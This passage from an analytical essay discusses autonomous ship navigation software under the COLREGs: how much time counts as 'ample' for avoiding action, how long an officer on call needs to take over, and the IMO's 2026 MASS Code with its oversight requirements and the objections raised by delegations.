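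It also matters which part of the reasoning the operator can see. Huang's chart displays every manoeuvre that would lead to a collision, but it would not show that the port turn conflicts with Rule 15, which is the one thing the operator is supposed to check. A label such as "crosses ahead of ship 2" would help more than a more detailed chart. For the Wärtsilä system, the most useful addition might be to display its main assumption, that the other ships will hold their course and speed, and to alert the operator as soon as one of them changes either.

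### When is time "ample"?

Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires a ship to take avoiding action "in ample time" and with due regard to good seamanship. The rules give no number for "ample", or for "early" in Rule 16. The example of the two crossing ships shows why a number is hard to set. The table gives the turn the first ship needs to pass a mile from the other, if it turns instantly and keeps its speed.

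| Time until the ships would meet | Distance between them | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 8.5 miles | 14° |
| 12 minutes | 4.2 miles | 27° |
| 6 minutes | 2.1 miles | 56° |
| 3 minutes | 1.1 miles | 141°, in practice too late |

The turn needed gets steadily larger the longer a ship waits, with no geometric threshold at which time stops being ample, so a programmer has to choose one. At Chalmers, experts chose 20 to 24 minutes after considering the area, the type of ship and the density of traffic. People had therefore judged what counted as ample time before the software started. On a real voyage those conditions change, and someone has to notice when the setting no longer suits them.

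The rules also conflict with the way engineers usually define the best solution. Huang's software looks for the smallest safe change, which at 24 minutes is a turn of about 14 degrees. The other ship's officer might not notice so slight a turn, so it may not satisfy Rule 8. An algorithm can include a minimum turn, but a 40-degree turn that the officer would notice may create a new danger with a third ship.

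Software on a ship that has right of way must also recognise when the other ship is failing to give way. A human officer judges this from a radio call or from small signs, such as a slight change in the angle of the other ship's lights. The software has only the other ship's track, which looks the same whether that ship's officer is about to turn or is asleep.

Vague rules make supervision harder too. Suppose an officer would turn 20 minutes before the ships meet, and the software plans to turn at 12 minutes. For eight minutes the officer cannot tell whether the software is waiting or has failed to detect the other ship, unless it displays the time of its planned turn. An officer who waits until the 12-minute mark, and then needs six minutes to understand the traffic and act, will have to turn by 56 degrees instead of 27. If 12 minutes is the latest acceptable time for a turn, the software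 has to turn, or ask for help, at least 18 minutes before the ships meet.

### An officer on call

An officer who is not on the bridge needs longer to respond. Many ships already leave the engine room unattended at night, with an alarm that calls the duty engineer. Some designers want to do the same with the bridge in quiet waters, so that the officer can rest or do other work while software keeps the lookout. A periodically unattended bridge fits the lowest of the four degrees of autonomy that the IMO used in its early work. Aylward and colleagues quote the definition of that degree, under which some operations may "at times be unsupervised" while seafarers aboard stand ready to take control.

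The warning must then do much more than a radar alarm does now. The Chalmers navigators were in control throughout, so that trial could not measure how long an absent officer needs to take over, but a rough estimate of the time available is possible. Suppose the ship must turn at least 12 minutes before it would meet another.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Radar tracks the other ship long enough to predict its motion | 3 minutes |
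| Officer hears the alarm and reaches the bridge | 3 minutes |
| Officer works out the traffic and chooses a manoeuvre (invented figure) | 5 minutes |
| Remaining time when the turn begins | 12 minutes |
| Total | 23 minutes |

The first figure is the time that the IMO's radar standard allows for a prediction. The second is the maximum time that its watch-alarm standard allows for a colleague to reach the bridge of a larger ship. The third is the least certain and probably varies the most. It could be a minute for one ship in clear weather, or much longer for a sleepy officer coming from a lit cabin into a dark wheelhouse with six ships on the radar.

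Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close 11.5 miles in 23 minutes. That is just within the 12-mile tracking range that the IMO requires of radars, so even this generous arrangement barely works for a large ship that shows up clearly. A small wooden fishing boat may not appear until it is much closer, and then the officer will arrive too late. Unless the software can avoid the boat by itself, somebody must be on the bridge.

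The officer also has to be able to rest. In the open sea, the traffic model gives a 72% chance of at least one alarm during eight hours of rest with a CPA limit of two miles, and a 47% chance with a limit of one mile. With one ship per 10 square miles, alarms would wake the officer about 16 times even with a half-mile limit. So the bridge can be unattended only in sparse traffic, and someone has to return before the traffic builds up rather than wait for the first alarm.

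Software that resolves ordinary encounters by itself would wake the officer less often, but mainly for encounters it could not solve. These are the hardest, and the officer would have to handle them just after waking. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony, though a ship usually offers more time to recover than a car or an industrial plant.

Existing alarms are badly suited to waking an officer when the bridge is unattended. Collision alarms sound only at the radar, so an officer asleep in a cabin would not hear them. The watch alarm does reach the cabins, but nobody would be on the bridge to reset it. The ship would need a collision alarm that sounds in the cabin and that the officer can cancel only on the bridge, so that the officer cannot silence it and go back to sleep.

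### The IMO's code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. Schuler's *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes it as the first international framework for autonomous commercial ships. The code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says it "entered into force", which here means only that governments can start to use it.

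Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. Before then, governments and companies are meant to report on their experience with the voluntary code. The committee's working group ran out of time to plan this phase in May, so the committee postponed the planning to its next session, in December 2026.

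The code covers ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions even if they have a crew on board, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* noted from an advanced draft. The adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), adds that better automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, applies the code when it considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship with an advisory system like Wärtsilä's would therefore probably not need the code, while one with an unattended bridge probably would.

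Ships that use the code must still follow the COLREGs and have no privileges over other ships. Each ship needs a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely, which may include a limit on traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six miles. If the ship leaves those conditions, it must enter a fallback state planned in advance, much as a car under UN Regulation 157 carries out its minimum-risk manoeuvre. The designers must show that this state does not create an intolerable risk. Stopping may not be enough, since the *Ceres I* and the *Stena Immaculate* were both at anchor when other ships hit them.

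### Responsible at all times

Under the code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the software is doing. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Remote operators may keep the watch from the centre. They need qualifications at least equal to those of a ship's officers, plus training in remote operation.

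The code also requires that those in charge be able to understand what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. When control passes between the ship and the shore, only one place may have it, and both must clearly display which one has it. A similar arrangement might have helped the crew of the *John S. McCain*, who lost track of which console had the steering.

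The IMO code does not say how long a person should have to take over. One paragraph requires "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control, using a vague phrase from the COLREGs. Another says that crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over". The first requirement would let operators do something else until the system alerts them, like the driver of a Level 3 car, while the second means they have to keep watching, like the driver of a Level 2 car. After an accident, an investigator could find that an operator failed to be prepared even though the system gave them too little time.

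A fixed time is arguably unsuitable for ships. Ten seconds suits most cars on a motorway, but the right time for a ship could be two minutes in a harbour or twenty minutes in the open sea. The code makes the applicant describe which tasks belong to people and which to software, in normal and emergency conditions, so that the flag state can judge the operators' workload. This could work well if flag states ask for a figure in minutes and for tests with operators who were not expecting a call. If they don't, designers will be free to define "ample" time as they find convenient.

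The workload could be heavy, because one remote centre may operate several ships. The chapter on manning allows a ship only one master at a time, but it does not forbid one master from having two ships. Suppose one person supervises three ships, each in traffic of one ship per 10 square miles, with alarm limits of half a mile and 15 minutes. By the same traffic model, at least two of them would have another vessel inside those limits about a third of the time. In the open sea, even with a two-mile limit, this would happen only about 0.5% of the time. The code does class an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm, and it suggests that the flag state may need to review its approval if a centre takes on a second ship.

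The code should at least make it easier to establish what happened. Ships must store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both the software's decisions and people's actions. Software must also be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it. A court could therefore look beyond the master, but the code does not specify how to divide liability between the master and those companies. The master is responsible at all times, even when the ship is hundreds of miles away and running software that someone else wrote, and is therefore an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

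### What governments and seafarers objected to

Most delegations supported adopting the code, but the committee's report records several objections. One country wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability (which doesn't require an injured person to prove fault) for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The same country also reserved the right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters, so complying with the voluntary code may not guarantee a ship access to every port.

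Another delegation objected to a paragraph that lets a flag state treat a remote centre as if it were directly connected to the ship's bridge, so that the usual watchkeeping rules can apply there. It argued that nobody had enough experience with such centres to decide this, but the paragraph stayed in. The objection is reasonable, because a person at a screen cannot hear a horn in fog or feel the ship move, and depends on a data link for everything else. Still, applying the watchkeeping rules to remote operators is better than leaving them without any.

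The Cook Islands said that the draft paid too little attention to the people involved, and asked what would happen to seafarers who lost their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. Saudi Arabia had proposed provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee put these off until the trial phase. The committee also saw no need yet for provisions on how a master may delegate duties. These postponements matter because the code relies on a person to intervene when the software fails, and the division of work between the master and the remote operators will decide who is watching while the master sleeps.

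In 2018 the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, surveyed almost 1,000 maritime professionals in a dozen countries. Aylward and colleagues report that 85% considered uncrewed, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety at sea, and 84% saw automation as a threat to jobs. Worry about jobs may have influenced the answers about safety, and the survey is now eight years old. The navigators who reacted positively at Chalmers were judging a system that gave advice and left them in command, so their reactions do not contradict the survey.

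Several delegations thought 2032 unrealistic for the mandatory code and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and accepted that the IMO might have to revisit it. Any extra years would be useful if governments spent them measuring how quickly remote and on-call officers can take over. Japan's existing project with four ships and two remote centres could supply some of that evidence.
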